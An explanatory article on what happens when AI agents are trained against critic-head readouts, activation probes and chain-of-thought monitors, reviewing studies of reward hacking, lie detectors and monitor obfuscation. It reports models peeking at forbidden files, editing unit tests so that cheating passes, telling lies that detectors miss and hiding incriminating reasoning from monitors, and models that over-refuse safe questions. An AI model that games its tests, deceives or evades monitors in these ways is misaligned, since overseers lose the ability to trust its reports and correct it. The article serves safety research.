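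Experience can correct R's score. When the agent carries out R, five complaints arrive instead of the one the head predicted, the head learns from the error, and the score falls to 4. But by then the agent has deceived customers, and it may go on to find another way of lying that the head also underestimates. If the developers freeze the head to protect it from training, the head can't learn from the error and R keeps its score of 8.

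As with the undetected lie in the earlier misconduct-button example, nothing corrects S, because the head predicts no complaints and none arrive.

The readouts also become less informative, even if the head hasn't changed. Suppose the harmful plans Q, R and S have readouts of 5, 1 and 0, and an alarm sounds at any readout above 3. If the agent chose the three plans equally often before the penalty, the alarm would catch a third of them. With the penalty, the agent avoids Q, so the alarm catches none. A developer who watched the readout fall as the agent moved from Q to R to S would see steady progress, even though the agent was still choosing harmful plans.

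This example is deliberately unfavourable to penalties because it assumes the agent can find R and S. A less capable agent might not find them. An honest plan with a task value above 9 and no complaints would also beat all four. Whether the penalty improves behaviour depends on which plans the agent can think of and how often the signal misses harm, and the readout is a poor indicator of either.

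### When more training starts to make things worse

With the same four plans, the agent's true value, meaning task value minus harm, can rise and then fall while its score keeps rising. Suppose each of the dishonest plans does 5 units of harm and P does 1. The true value is then 5 for P and 4 for each of the others. If the agent starts with Q and discovers P, R and S in that order, its score rises from 4 to 5, 8 and then 9, while the true value rises from 4 to 5 and then falls back to 4.

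*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. All the possible policies together fill a shape with flat faces in that space.

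Developers want the agent to move in the direction of the true reward, but they train it on a proxy that points in a somewhat different direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, training from a point inside the shape at first increases both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and can't go any further in the proxy's direction, so training continues along the face. If the proxy differs enough from the true reward, moving along the face can lower the true reward while the proxy still rises. The risk grows with more training, because each new face changes the direction again.

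Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems, and blended pairs of random rewards to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it does not estimate how often a penalty on a critic head would backfire. Their theory does apply to such a penalty, as long as the readout assigns a fixed number to each state and action.

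The strength of the penalty affects the angle. As a simplification, treat task value, detected harm and undetected harm as three equally important directions at right angles to one another. The true reward is task value minus both kinds of harm, while the proxy is task value minus λ times detected harm. The angle between them satisfies

cos θ = (1 + λ) / √(3(1 + λ²))

With no penalty, θ is about 55 degrees. It falls to its minimum of about 35 degrees at λ = 1, then rises to about 51 degrees at λ = 10. In this model, a moderate penalty brings training closer to what the developers want, but a very large one loses most of that benefit. No value of λ makes up for the harm that the sensors miss.

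Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. It ends training when the proxy gains too little for each unit of change in the policy, with a threshold that depends on an upper bound for the angle θ. The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Developers would also have to know the bound, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive check, such as expert judgement. For a readout penalty, that check would have to find harms like those in plan S, which the signal does not detect.

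### Training through the head

An attached penalty can lower a readout while the agent goes on behaving exactly as before. Suppose a head is learning to predict a signal y. Its usual loss is the squared error (v − y)², where v is the readout. If developers add a penalty of λv and let the gradient pass through the head, training minimises

(v − y)² + λv

The derivative with respect to v is 2(v − y) + λ, which is zero when

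v = y − λ/2

With y = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, the readout settles at 0.4. An alarm set to sound at 0.5 would have sounded before training but now stays silent, although the expected signal is still 0.6.

If every readout fell by the same 0.2, developers could lower the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The readouts would still rank plans in the same order, and no information would be lost. A uniform fall requires a network that can adjust each readout freely and a penalty that applies equally to all of them.

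Developers may be more inclined to penalise only readouts above the alarm level, the ones that worry them. The penalty is then λ(v − 0.5) when v is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. With λ still at 0.4, a plan with y = 0.8 reads 0.6 and a plan with y = 0.3 still reads 0.3. Every plan with y between 0.5 and 0.7 reads exactly 0.5, so the head no longer distinguishes between plans in the range where the developers most need it to, and moving the alarm level cannot restore those differences.

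The shift also grows when accurate signals are scarce. If only a fraction p of the agent's thoughts lead to a signal that can train the head, while the penalty applies to all of them, the readout settles at

v = y − λ/(2p)

When one thought in ten leads to a signal, a λ of 0.04 is enough to lower the readout by 0.2. A head that predicts rare, serious events would be especially easy to distort.

Attaching a penalty to a readout trains the head to output low numbers as well as to predict accurately, and these objectives can conflict. The same conflict arose over spiders in the visual system of Ned, the imaginary camper.

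### Why a shared trunk makes an attached penalty worse

The calculation so far treats each readout as a number that training can set directly. In a real network, the readout is closer to the weighted sum of trunk features described earlier. An attached penalty lowers it by changing both the head's weights on those features and the features themselves. Other heads that share the trunk use the same features, so they may become less accurate too. If each head had its own network, the damage would stay within that network.

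The actor also uses the trunk and may still need the information that the penalty suppresses. For example, an insurance agent that profits from lying must track which of its statements are lies. Suppose feature x₁ represents "the agent is lying" and the penalised head reads only x₁. Training can shift that information to x₂, which the actor reads but the head does not. The readout then falls to zero even though the actor can still plan the lie.

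Fel and colleagues analysed a simple version of this process. In their model, one layer encodes the input and another uses the encoding to produce an output. Between them, a fixed filter removes the directions that carry an unwanted concept, which corresponds to an extremely strong penalty. Training then changes the encoding of that concept at the rate

dW•/dt = −(Pw) E(δx•)

Here W• is the encoding of the concept, x• is the concept's value in the input, δ is the output error, and Pw is the part of the output layer's reading direction that the filter doesn't block. As long as the concept would help reduce the output error, the right-hand side isn't zero, and a new encoding immediately starts to grow along a direction the output layer already reads. The old encoding receives no gradient, so it stays unchanged behind the filter.

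They found a similar result for residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Most large language models are residual networks. Training pushes every block below the filter to rebuild the concept. By analogy, a penalty on one critic head could affect the whole trunk beneath it, so moving the head to a slightly different layer may not help.

Researchers often call the result obfuscation, meaning that the unwanted behaviour persists but the monitor no longer detects it. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention", because "obfuscation" suggests an intention to conceal, which the mathematics doesn't require. Using the information still earns reward on the task, so training produces a way of using it that the penalty doesn't cover.

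Detaching the penalty removes its direct pressure on the features, and Fel and colleagues found that their original probes usually stayed much more accurate when the penalty was detached. But the features still change because the agent keeps updating the trunk as it learns, so a head that shares the trunk can become less accurate even if no gradient passes through the readout. Continued training on the real signal can correct the head, but only for events reflected in that signal.

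### Rewarding a high readout

Developers might instead reward a readout they want to increase, such as predicted operator approval. Most of the calculations carry over with the sign reversed. An attached reward gives v = y + λ/2, so with λ = 0.4, the head outputs 0.6 for a plan whose true expected approval is 0.4. With a detached reward, the agent gains equally from real approval and from the head overrating its plans.

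The timing works out differently, however, if the agent receives λ times the readout at every step. Approval that arrives n steps later is again worth λ(n + 1)γⁿ, so with γ at 0.9, approval nine steps away is worth 3.87 times as much as approval now. An agent could therefore do better by delaying the handover of finished work, because it earns a reward at each step for approval that is still to come. This has a limit, because the head eventually learns to stop predicting approval that never arrives. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive because, as Wiewiora notes, an agent cannot gain a net benefit from the shaping reward by cycling through a sequence of states.

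The counterpart of plan S is a plan that produces undeserved approval. The agent might flatter the operator or hide defects in its work. This could be easier to investigate than an undetected lie, because each approval leaves a record that someone can compare with the work, whereas a lie that nobody notices prompts no complaint to check.

### How value moves to a head that nobody penalises

A plan can satisfy several drives, so penalising one head may leave another to support the same behaviour. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability* compares a reward component to a river that feeds many streams, each of which supports its own habits. When the river stops, the habits that depend on it gradually disappear, but a habit fed by two rivers would survive the loss of either one.

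With λ = 1, penalising curiosity has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so plan B, the exploration plan, scores −0.1 and plan A scores 0.6. Suppose the agent then finds that the operator appreciates a short report after each exploration, and the helping readout for plan B rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Plan B's total becomes 0.7, which is higher than plan A's, so the agent goes back to exploring.

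The heads may all be accurate in this case. The curiosity head still reads 0.9, so a developer who looks at it can tell that the plan involves plenty of exploration. But the contributions to the total now suggest that the agent explores purely to help. They don't show that it began attaching reports to its explorations only after the penalty made it no longer worthwhile to explore without them.

The insurance agent is harder to monitor. Lying was profitable all along because it increased sales, and a sales head estimates the value of those sales. When the agent moves from Q to S, the complaints readout falls to zero and the sales readout stays high. The developers hoped for a high sales readout, but it doesn't distinguish honest sales from dishonest ones. Penalising that readout as well would discourage the agent from selling insurance, which is its job.

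An attached penalty can also transfer value between heads without any change in the plan. Byrnes's design trains each head on its own error, but developers might add a term to keep the total accurate as well, since the agent relies on the total when it chooses. With two heads and a penalty on the first, the loss would be

(v₁ − y₁)² + (v₂ − y₂)² + μ(v₁ + v₂ − y₁ − y₂)² + λv₁

where μ sets the importance of an accurate total. With λ = 0.4 and μ = 1, the penalised head reads about 0.13 too low and the other about 0.07 too high. As μ increases, both errors approach 0.1 and cancel out. The agent then ranks its plans correctly, and a developer who checks the total against later rewards finds nothing wrong, although both of the readouts that explain it are false.

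## What happened when models were trained against probes of their activations?

No published experiment appears to have penalised a critic head and then checked how much people could still learn from its readout. The closest measurements come from two areas. Safe reinforcement learning engineers train agents to keep a critic's estimate low, and some have compared the estimate with actual outcomes. Language model researchers have penalised a model for the output of a probe (a small classifier that detects one concept in the model's internal activations) and then retested the probe.

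### Critics that predict costs

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. It has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost below a limit. Many of these agents have one critic that predicts future reward, Q_r, and another that predicts future cost, Q_c. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common method that trains the agent to maximise

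Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)

where d is the limit. The software raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimate is below. Since d is the same for every action, it doesn't affect which action scores best. In the terms of Byrnes's design, the cost critic is a drive head with a weight of −λ, and the software keeps adjusting that weight.

To check whether such a critic stays accurate, Wu and colleagues trained an agent on simulated control tasks and measured the true cost of its current policy over 100 episodes. On the two example tasks they present, the critic's estimates were well below the measured cost, and the agent often exceeded its limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two other training methods, averaging each measurement over 1,000 episodes. They also found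 that the estimates were consistently too low in several environments.

Both papers attribute the error to the selection effect that also distorts plan search. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The agent picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 8 three times out of four, so the chosen estimate averages 9 while the true cost is 10. Temporal-difference learning then spreads the error to earlier steps, because the critic uses the low estimate as part of its target for the previous step. If this happened at every step with a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's estimates could end up 9 units too low.

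The simulator recorded every real cost, and these critics kept learning from those costs throughout training. Even this accurate signal was not enough to keep the readout accurate while the agent was being trained to lower it. A developer who relied on the readout would have overestimated the agent's safety.

These experiments differ from a readout penalty on a critic head. Neither group asked whether a person could use the estimates to understand the agent. The gradient guided changes to the actor's actions but did not change the critic's features, so the experiments don't test an attached penalty. Estimates that are too low everywhere might still rank plans correctly.

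Both groups reduced the violations. Wu and colleagues trained several cost critics from different starting weights and used their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which raises the estimate when the critics disagree. Gao and colleagues stored unsafe states in a memory and added an extra cost to any state that resembled them. These changes make the agent more careful, but the resulting number is deliberately cautious and no longer simply forecasts the signal.

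### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions. Its prompt gives a range that contains the target and forbids the model from opening a second file, which contains the exact target.

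A correct answer on the nth attempt earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n (1 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second), and failure earns nothing. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model peeked at the forbidden file, so peeking is an easy way to earn more. The model can also get the full reward without peeking, because the target is always the lowest number in the range. "Honest solving" in this experiment means only that the model solved the problem without opening the file.

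The team fitted a probe to the original model's activations at the points where it called a tool, using examples of permitted and forbidden calls. Some runs used a simpler reader, the difference between the average activations for cheating and for proper work. During training, each game's score was the highest value the reader gave at any point in the game. The software compared scores within groups of 32 games. A game that scored one standard deviation above its group's average lost up to 0.4 of its reward, and a game that scored below the average gained reward.

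Without a penalty, the share of games in which the model peeked rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction in the activations made no difference, so an extra term in the reward was not enough by itself. Discarding every game in which the model peeked worked in only one run out of three.

All the penalties based on the concept itself stopped the peeking within about ten updates. But when the team retested the probe, the results depended on how the team had applied the penalty during training. The figures below are from the end of training, after 150 updates.

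| Penalty | Honest solving | Balanced accuracy of original probe | Balanced accuracy of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached, score from the model itself | 0.96–0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Detached, score from a separate frozen model | 0.96–0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Attached, score from the model itself | 0.96–0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

Balanced accuracy averages how often the probe flags a forbidden call and how often it clears a permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5. Before training, the original probe scored 0.98, equivalent to classifying 196 of 200 calls correctly when half are forbidden. After training with the attached penalty, it scored 0.57, or 114 of 200. The models behaved almost identically, but the original probe was only slightly better than guessing on the one trained with the attached penalty.

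A refitted probe could still find the information that distinguished forbidden from permitted calls, but the attached penalty had moved it. The direction that best separated the two ended up roughly 58 degrees from where it started, compared with 41 to 49 degrees for the other penalised models. The original probe also lost about a tenth of its accuracy when no gradient passed through it, so a detached penalty does not guarantee that a fixed probe keeps working.

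For these tests, the team took games that the original model had played and ran that text through each trained model. Using the same text isolates changes in the features. The tests don't show whether the probe would detect a new kind of cheating that a model discovered during training.

The change in behavior did carry over to another task. In a chess environment with a forbidden file containing the best move, the original model peeked at the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it peeked in 99% of chess puzzles. Models trained with any of the penalties peeked in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly, although they had never trained on chess. The model scored by the frozen reader reached the 71%.

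### Five levels of monitoring

A failed probe may mean that the model no longer represents the concept, or only that the representation has moved. Fel and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking how much of the original monitor they have to replace to read the concept again.

| Level | Monitor | What has changed from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Nothing |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer | The direction it reads |
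| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| 5 | A separate model that examines the input or output | Everything |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one can also respond to interactions between them. In Countdown with an attached penalty, monitoring failed at level 1 and succeeded at level 2. A level 5 monitor does not use the trained model's internals, so it can succeed without showing anything about the model's internal state.

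The team needed level 3 in an experiment with an image classifier. The classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but in the training photographs every waterbird appeared in front of water and every landbird in front of land. The team used a method called LEACE to remove all linear traces of the background at one of the classifier's intermediate layers while it continued to train. They measured monitoring by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At that layer, a nonlinear probe still detected the background, with a score above 0.98. The original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, so the linear probes alone would have suggested that the background was gone. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

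When other methods were applied at the classifier's last layer, even a refitted nonlinear probe could not detect the background. Fel and colleagues interpret this as real erasure, meaning that the network had stopped encoding the background at that layer. A monitor may therefore stop detecting a concept because the concept is gone. Only a comparison across levels can distinguish this from a case where the network still encodes the concept but the monitor misses it.

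Another experiment penalised a concept's influence on the model's output instead of its presence in the activations. The concept was sycophancy, measured as how often a language model changes its answer to a factual question after a user objects. Training OLMo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers normally makes it more sycophantic, even though another model that checked the pairs found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its earlier level and the model still improved on general benchmarks. The original reader's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe's stayed perfect. The nearest equivalent in Byrnes's design would be to lower a drive head's weight, which leaves the agent free to represent the signal but stops it from choosing plans on that basis.

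### Training a model not to give harmful answers

In Countdown, most of the reward came from the game. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues took the whole reward from a probe of the model's activations. They trained two small language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed, to give fewer harmful answers. An extra term in the training objective kept each model close to a teacher model.

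One method, from earlier work by Libon and colleagues, uses an attached penalty, which lowers a harmfulness probe's score directly through the activations. The method refits the probe after every update. Fel and colleagues compared it with a detached reward based on a reader of a frozen copy of the original model. For each method, they chose the least harmful version of the model that kept 95% of its usefulness and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions. The harmfulness scores below run from 0 to 1.

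| Measure | Model | Before training | Attached penalty | Detached reward from frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Harmfulness | Llama | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Safe questions answered | Mistral | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Safe questions answered | Llama | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Safe questions answered, new set | Mistral | 91% | 91% | 67% |
| Safe questions answered, new set | Llama | 89% | 86% | 81% |
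| AUROC of original probe | Mistral | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of original probe | Llama | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The detached reward reduced harm further and left the original probe almost intact, but the models refused more. Mistral refused a third of the safe questions that had not been used to choose the model. Each setting was run with only one random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

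The two methods differ in their readers as well as their gradients, so the table can't show which difference damaged the probe. Other runs suggest the gradient did. When the team used the probe as a detached reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Adding an attached penalty to a method that read only the frozen copy lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. A refitted linear probe could still score 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates with the attached penalty.

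Longer training pushed the original probe below chance. After 400 updates with the attached penalty, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually gave a safe answer a higher harmfulness score than a harmful one. Refitted linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. The penalty acted at layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards. This is consistent with the expectation that an attached penalty on one head would affect other heads on the same trunk.

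Long training with the frozen probe caused a different problem. The models began to answer harmful requests with long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe questions and Llama 58%. Neither monitor showed this, since the original probe still scored about 0.85 and measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01. The probe's score was no longer a good guide to useful behaviour, even though the features it depended on were almost undamaged.

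### When the penalty enters only through the reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that detaching the penalty is not enough to protect a probe, although the Goodfire results could suggest that it is. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could earn the reward for a correct solution by replacing the code that tested it. They repeated each experiment ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time.

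The probe was trained on other datasets to detect cheating, and its threshold was set to flag 5% of innocent answers. The model lost reward during training when the probe flagged an answer. Most runs ended with the model cheating anyway, and its performance without the loophole was slightly worse than before training.

Wong and colleagues then separated two reasons for a low probe score by running each answer through both the original model and the trained one. If the probe gave a low score in the original model, the trained model was exploiting an error the probe already made on that kind of answer. If the same text scored lower in the trained model than in the original, training had changed the features. They called the difference between the two scores representation drift.

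In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to exploit the probe's existing errors. Its activations drifted later, after it was already cheating routinely. By then, the trained model's activations produced probe scores that were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. No gradient had passed through the probe. In critic-head terms, a detached penalty first moved the agent towards plans that the head already underestimated, and then the head's errors grew.

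Wong and colleagues contrast this with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which models changed their representations when training directly minimised a loss that included the probe. They also credit that paper with showing that training against a detector can lead to either honesty or obfuscation. They note that some earlier experiments, including those in that paper, used prompts, extra training or length penalties to get the model to cheat, which may affect how well the results transfer.

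Better training data for the probe improved behaviour but did not always preserve legibility. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe to answers from three runs in which the model had cheated freely. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, the model never started cheating and the probe's scores did not drift. They also used the probe in seven runs with new orderings of the problems. The penalty again suppressed cheating, but the scores drifted by 0.32, at least as much as with the cruder probe, so developers could not have trusted the probe after those seven runs.

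Wong and colleagues prevented drift by dropping flagged answers from training without imposing a penalty. The probe's scores for a given text stayed the same, so it could still detect what it had detected before. But the model learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

Penalties that made up more of the total reward suppressed cheating better (a correlation of −0.65 with the share of runs that failed) but also came with more drift (a weaker correlation, of −0.24). In one of the harshest settings, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model gave only wrong answers.

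The probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by reversing some correct answers at random. Those that were right 90% or 70% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can exploit a real probe's errors because they follow a pattern, which random errors don't. In another of their environments, where the model wrote biographies and could score well by inventing facts, a probe detected 68% of the fabrications in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

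Training against a language model that judged the finished text, which is monitoring at level 5, lowered that judge's accuracy by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Replacing a monitor that was trained against with an unused one may therefore restore less accuracy than developers expect when both have the same weaknesses.

It isn't clear why detached penalties did less damage in the Goodfire experiments. One plausible reason is that the Countdown penalty ended the cheating within about ten updates, so the model had little to gain afterwards from lower scores on forbidden calls. In the programming experiment, drift appeared only after the model had settled into cheating. The models, tasks and probes also differed. Goodfire tested its probe on the original model's games, while Wong and colleagues tracked answers that the model wrote during training.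 Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct kind of pressure. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. This training can reward deception, because people who don't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth. Cundy and Gleave asked whether using a lie detector to warn the people comparing the answers would help.

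The dataset contained about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks whether an app has had any problems, and the model's background notes describe an incident in which the app showed unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The detector was a linear probe of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was trained on the 5% of examples for which true labels were available.

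For the rest of the data, a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

An ordinary lie is worth less than the truth whenever p is above one third. But a lie of a kind that the detector always misses is worth 2 whatever p is, so a model that can search for such lies can gain by telling them.

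Cundy and Gleave's results fit this calculation. They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answers, which gives the model little chance to explore. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones, so it can discover new kinds of answers. Some models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers and escaped detection, while the rate with DPO stayed below 25% as long as the detector caught a realistic share of lies.

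GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught a high enough share of lies or when KL regularisation was strong. Cundy and Gleave could raise the share of lies caught from about 35% to 99.8% by letting the detector wrongly flag 25% of truthful answers instead of none. KL regularisation penalises a model in proportion to its KL divergence from a reference model, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. If the reference model is honest, this penalty discourages the model from becoming deceptive. It would help less if the model started out dishonest.

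Cundy and Gleave used the lie detector only to label answers for training, and they always ran it on the original model's activations, so changes in the trained model's features could not affect its readings. The deception it missed must have come from what the models wrote, which means that freezing a detector is not enough to keep a model honest. The test was fairly simple, since a lie meant an answer that contradicted information in the conversation, and the models had up to 8 billion parameters.

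### From probes to critic heads

These experiments can inform predictions about critic heads only by analogy, and some of the differences matter a great deal.

| | Probe | Critic head |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Examples that people have labelled | A signal the agent receives |
| Estimates | Whether a concept is present now | How much of the signal will arrive later |
| Keeps learning | Only if someone refits it | Yes, unless developers freeze it |
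| Helps to shape the features | Only through an attached penalty | Yes, if its prediction error trains the trunk |
| Affects the agent's choices | Only if developers train on it | Yes, if it is a drive head |

A critic head keeps learning, so it resembles a probe refitted after every update. In the Goodfire experiments with language models, refitted linear probes nearly always recovered the concept, even after an attached penalty had ruined the original probe. A critic head with access to the same features could therefore follow a concept that moved, as long as it kept receiving the signal. Its prediction error might also preserve useful features in the trunk, whereas the harmfulness probe had nothing comparable.

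Refitting the probe also changes how well the penalty works. In the harmlessness experiment, an attached penalty with a fixed probe left harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.62 after 50 updates. When the team refitted the probe after each update, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of safe questions. Training can easily satisfy the penalty by moving the concept away from a fixed probe, and continual refitting removes that option.

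Recalculating the filter during training may still leave the network harder ways to keep the feature. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network, using the kind of filter described earlier but recalculating it at regular intervals. When they recalculated it every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read, and the probe explained at least 90% of the feature's variation. When they recalculated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained less than 2% of the variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network still used the feature, and its accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum possible of 0.806.

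By analogy, a critic head that computes a simple weighted sum could end up detecting almost none of the information that the actor still had. A head with a few layers of its own would be more likely to detect it. The result comes from one run of a toy network, and the filter was far harsher than a moderate readout penalty. In the harmlessness runs, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the margin was similar in a model without any penalty, so those runs showed little sign of the effect.

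The cost critics show that continual learning solves only part of the problem. They had a record of every cost and still gave low estimates, because the agent kept choosing actions whose costs they underestimated. A probe refitted on a fixed set of examples doesn't face this pressure, because the agent can't influence the examples.

The biggest difference between the Countdown probe and a critic head is what each learns from. Fel and colleagues could refit the probe because they knew which calls were forbidden, including calls that had earned the model a full reward. A critic head learns only from its signal. If the Countdown agent had a head trained on complaints from an operator who never looked at the file-access record, the head would miss peeking just as the misconduct-button head missed undetected lies. A probe fitted to labelled examples of the same features might still detect every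 peek.

However, a signal can be useful without being complete, and the artificial monitors of Wong and colleagues help to show why. Suppose the operator checks every game but misjudges 30% of them at random, complaining about some honest games and passing some in which the agent peeked. A head that accurately predicts these complaints will read 0.7 for a plan to peek and 0.3 for an honest plan. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would separate the two perfectly, despite the operator's frequent mistakes, because the head averages out random errors.

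## What does training against chain-of-thought monitors show about critic heads?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, may contain several attempts at a problem, plans for using tools and corrections of earlier mistakes. Developers can pass it to a monitor, usually a second language model instructed to look for signs of misconduct. Like a readout, the text can reveal what an agent is about to do and why. But the agent writes the text itself, so training can change the text the monitor reads without changing what the agent does.

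In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring. They also warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

### Penalising incriminating reasoning

Much of that concern goes back to a March 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described two uses of a monitor at OpenAI. In the first, the monitor only observed while OpenAI trained its most advanced model of the time on programming tasks. The model had to add features to a code repository until every unit test (a short program that checks one piece of code) passed. It found two tricks that worked almost everywhere. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise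 an error that made the testing software skip them.

Simple text searches could find both tricks afterwards, so the team knew how many cases the monitor should have caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. It caught 60% of cases from the agent's actions and final output alone, and 95% when it was also given the reasoning.

The team then trained a smaller agent against the monitor. The agent could edit the unit tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. With an ordinary reward, the agent cheated more and more, and said so in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all the cheating.

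In a second version, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent cheated less and solved more problems honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell almost to zero. In a typical case, the agent wrote about possible fixes and which files to look at, then changed a test so it would always pass.

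The policy-gradient formula used earlier for readout penalties helps to explain this. Let z be the reasoning, o the output that follows it, and M(z) the monitor's score. If developers subtract that score from the reward, the penalty acts on the agent through two terms:

gradient of the average penalty = E[M(z) ∇log π(z)] + E[M(z) ∇log π(o | z)]

The first term makes incriminating text less likely. The second would change what the agent does after writing a given text, but it averages to zero. The score is already fixed by then, and the probabilities of the possible outputs must add up to 1, so the changes cancel. The penalty therefore acts directly on what the agent writes, but not on what it does next. OpenAI's reward combined its two conditions differently but had a similar effect, since after an innocent text the agent's reward depends only on passing the tests.

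A critic head has some protection from this because an agent samples its words but not its readouts, so only an attached penalty can directly lower the readout for a given plan. The monitor's collapse is therefore closer to what an attached penalty could do to a critic head, even though no gradient passed through GPT-4o.

The protection is incomplete because a brain-like agent chooses its thoughts, and the head evaluates only the current one. The agent could learn to think about a plan without the part that raises the readout, like the engineer who stops before imagining how a product might fail. Such a thought would serve the same purpose as the innocent text in OpenAI's experiment.

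Two details limit what the experiment shows. The monitor that failed could not see the agent's actions, and Baker and colleagues note that such simple cheating would have been easy to catch if the monitor had seen them. They also expect complicated cheating to be harder without explicit reasoning, although they think this will become less of an obstacle as models improve.

The team compared the two agents by letting each retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the ordinary agent and no more dishonest ones. About a quarter of the way through training, accepted solutions that cheated became much more common for the penalised agent, while the rate for the ordinary agent stayed low. The team could see this change only because it had an independent test for cheating. Baker and colleagues concluded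 that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly less capable model, in exchange for not training on the model's reasoning.

### When graders see only the answer

Developers can try to avoid shaping the reasoning by hiding it from the graders, so that the reward depends only on the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, presents evidence that this can still make the reasoning less informative. The researchers call the effect feedback spillover and identify two mechanisms behind it.

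Parametric spillover occurs because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer. Training it to write safe-looking answers may make all its writing look safer. Conditional spillover occurs because the answer depends on the reasoning before it. If innocent reasoning tends to lead to innocent answers, the reward for the answer also reinforces the reasoning. In the formula, replacing M(z) with a penalty on the output, P(o), gives

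gradient of the average penalty = E[P(o) ∇log π(z)] + E[P(o) ∇log π(o | z)]

The first term produces conditional spillover. The second is the pressure developers want, but it also causes parametric spillover because it updates weights the model uses when it reasons.

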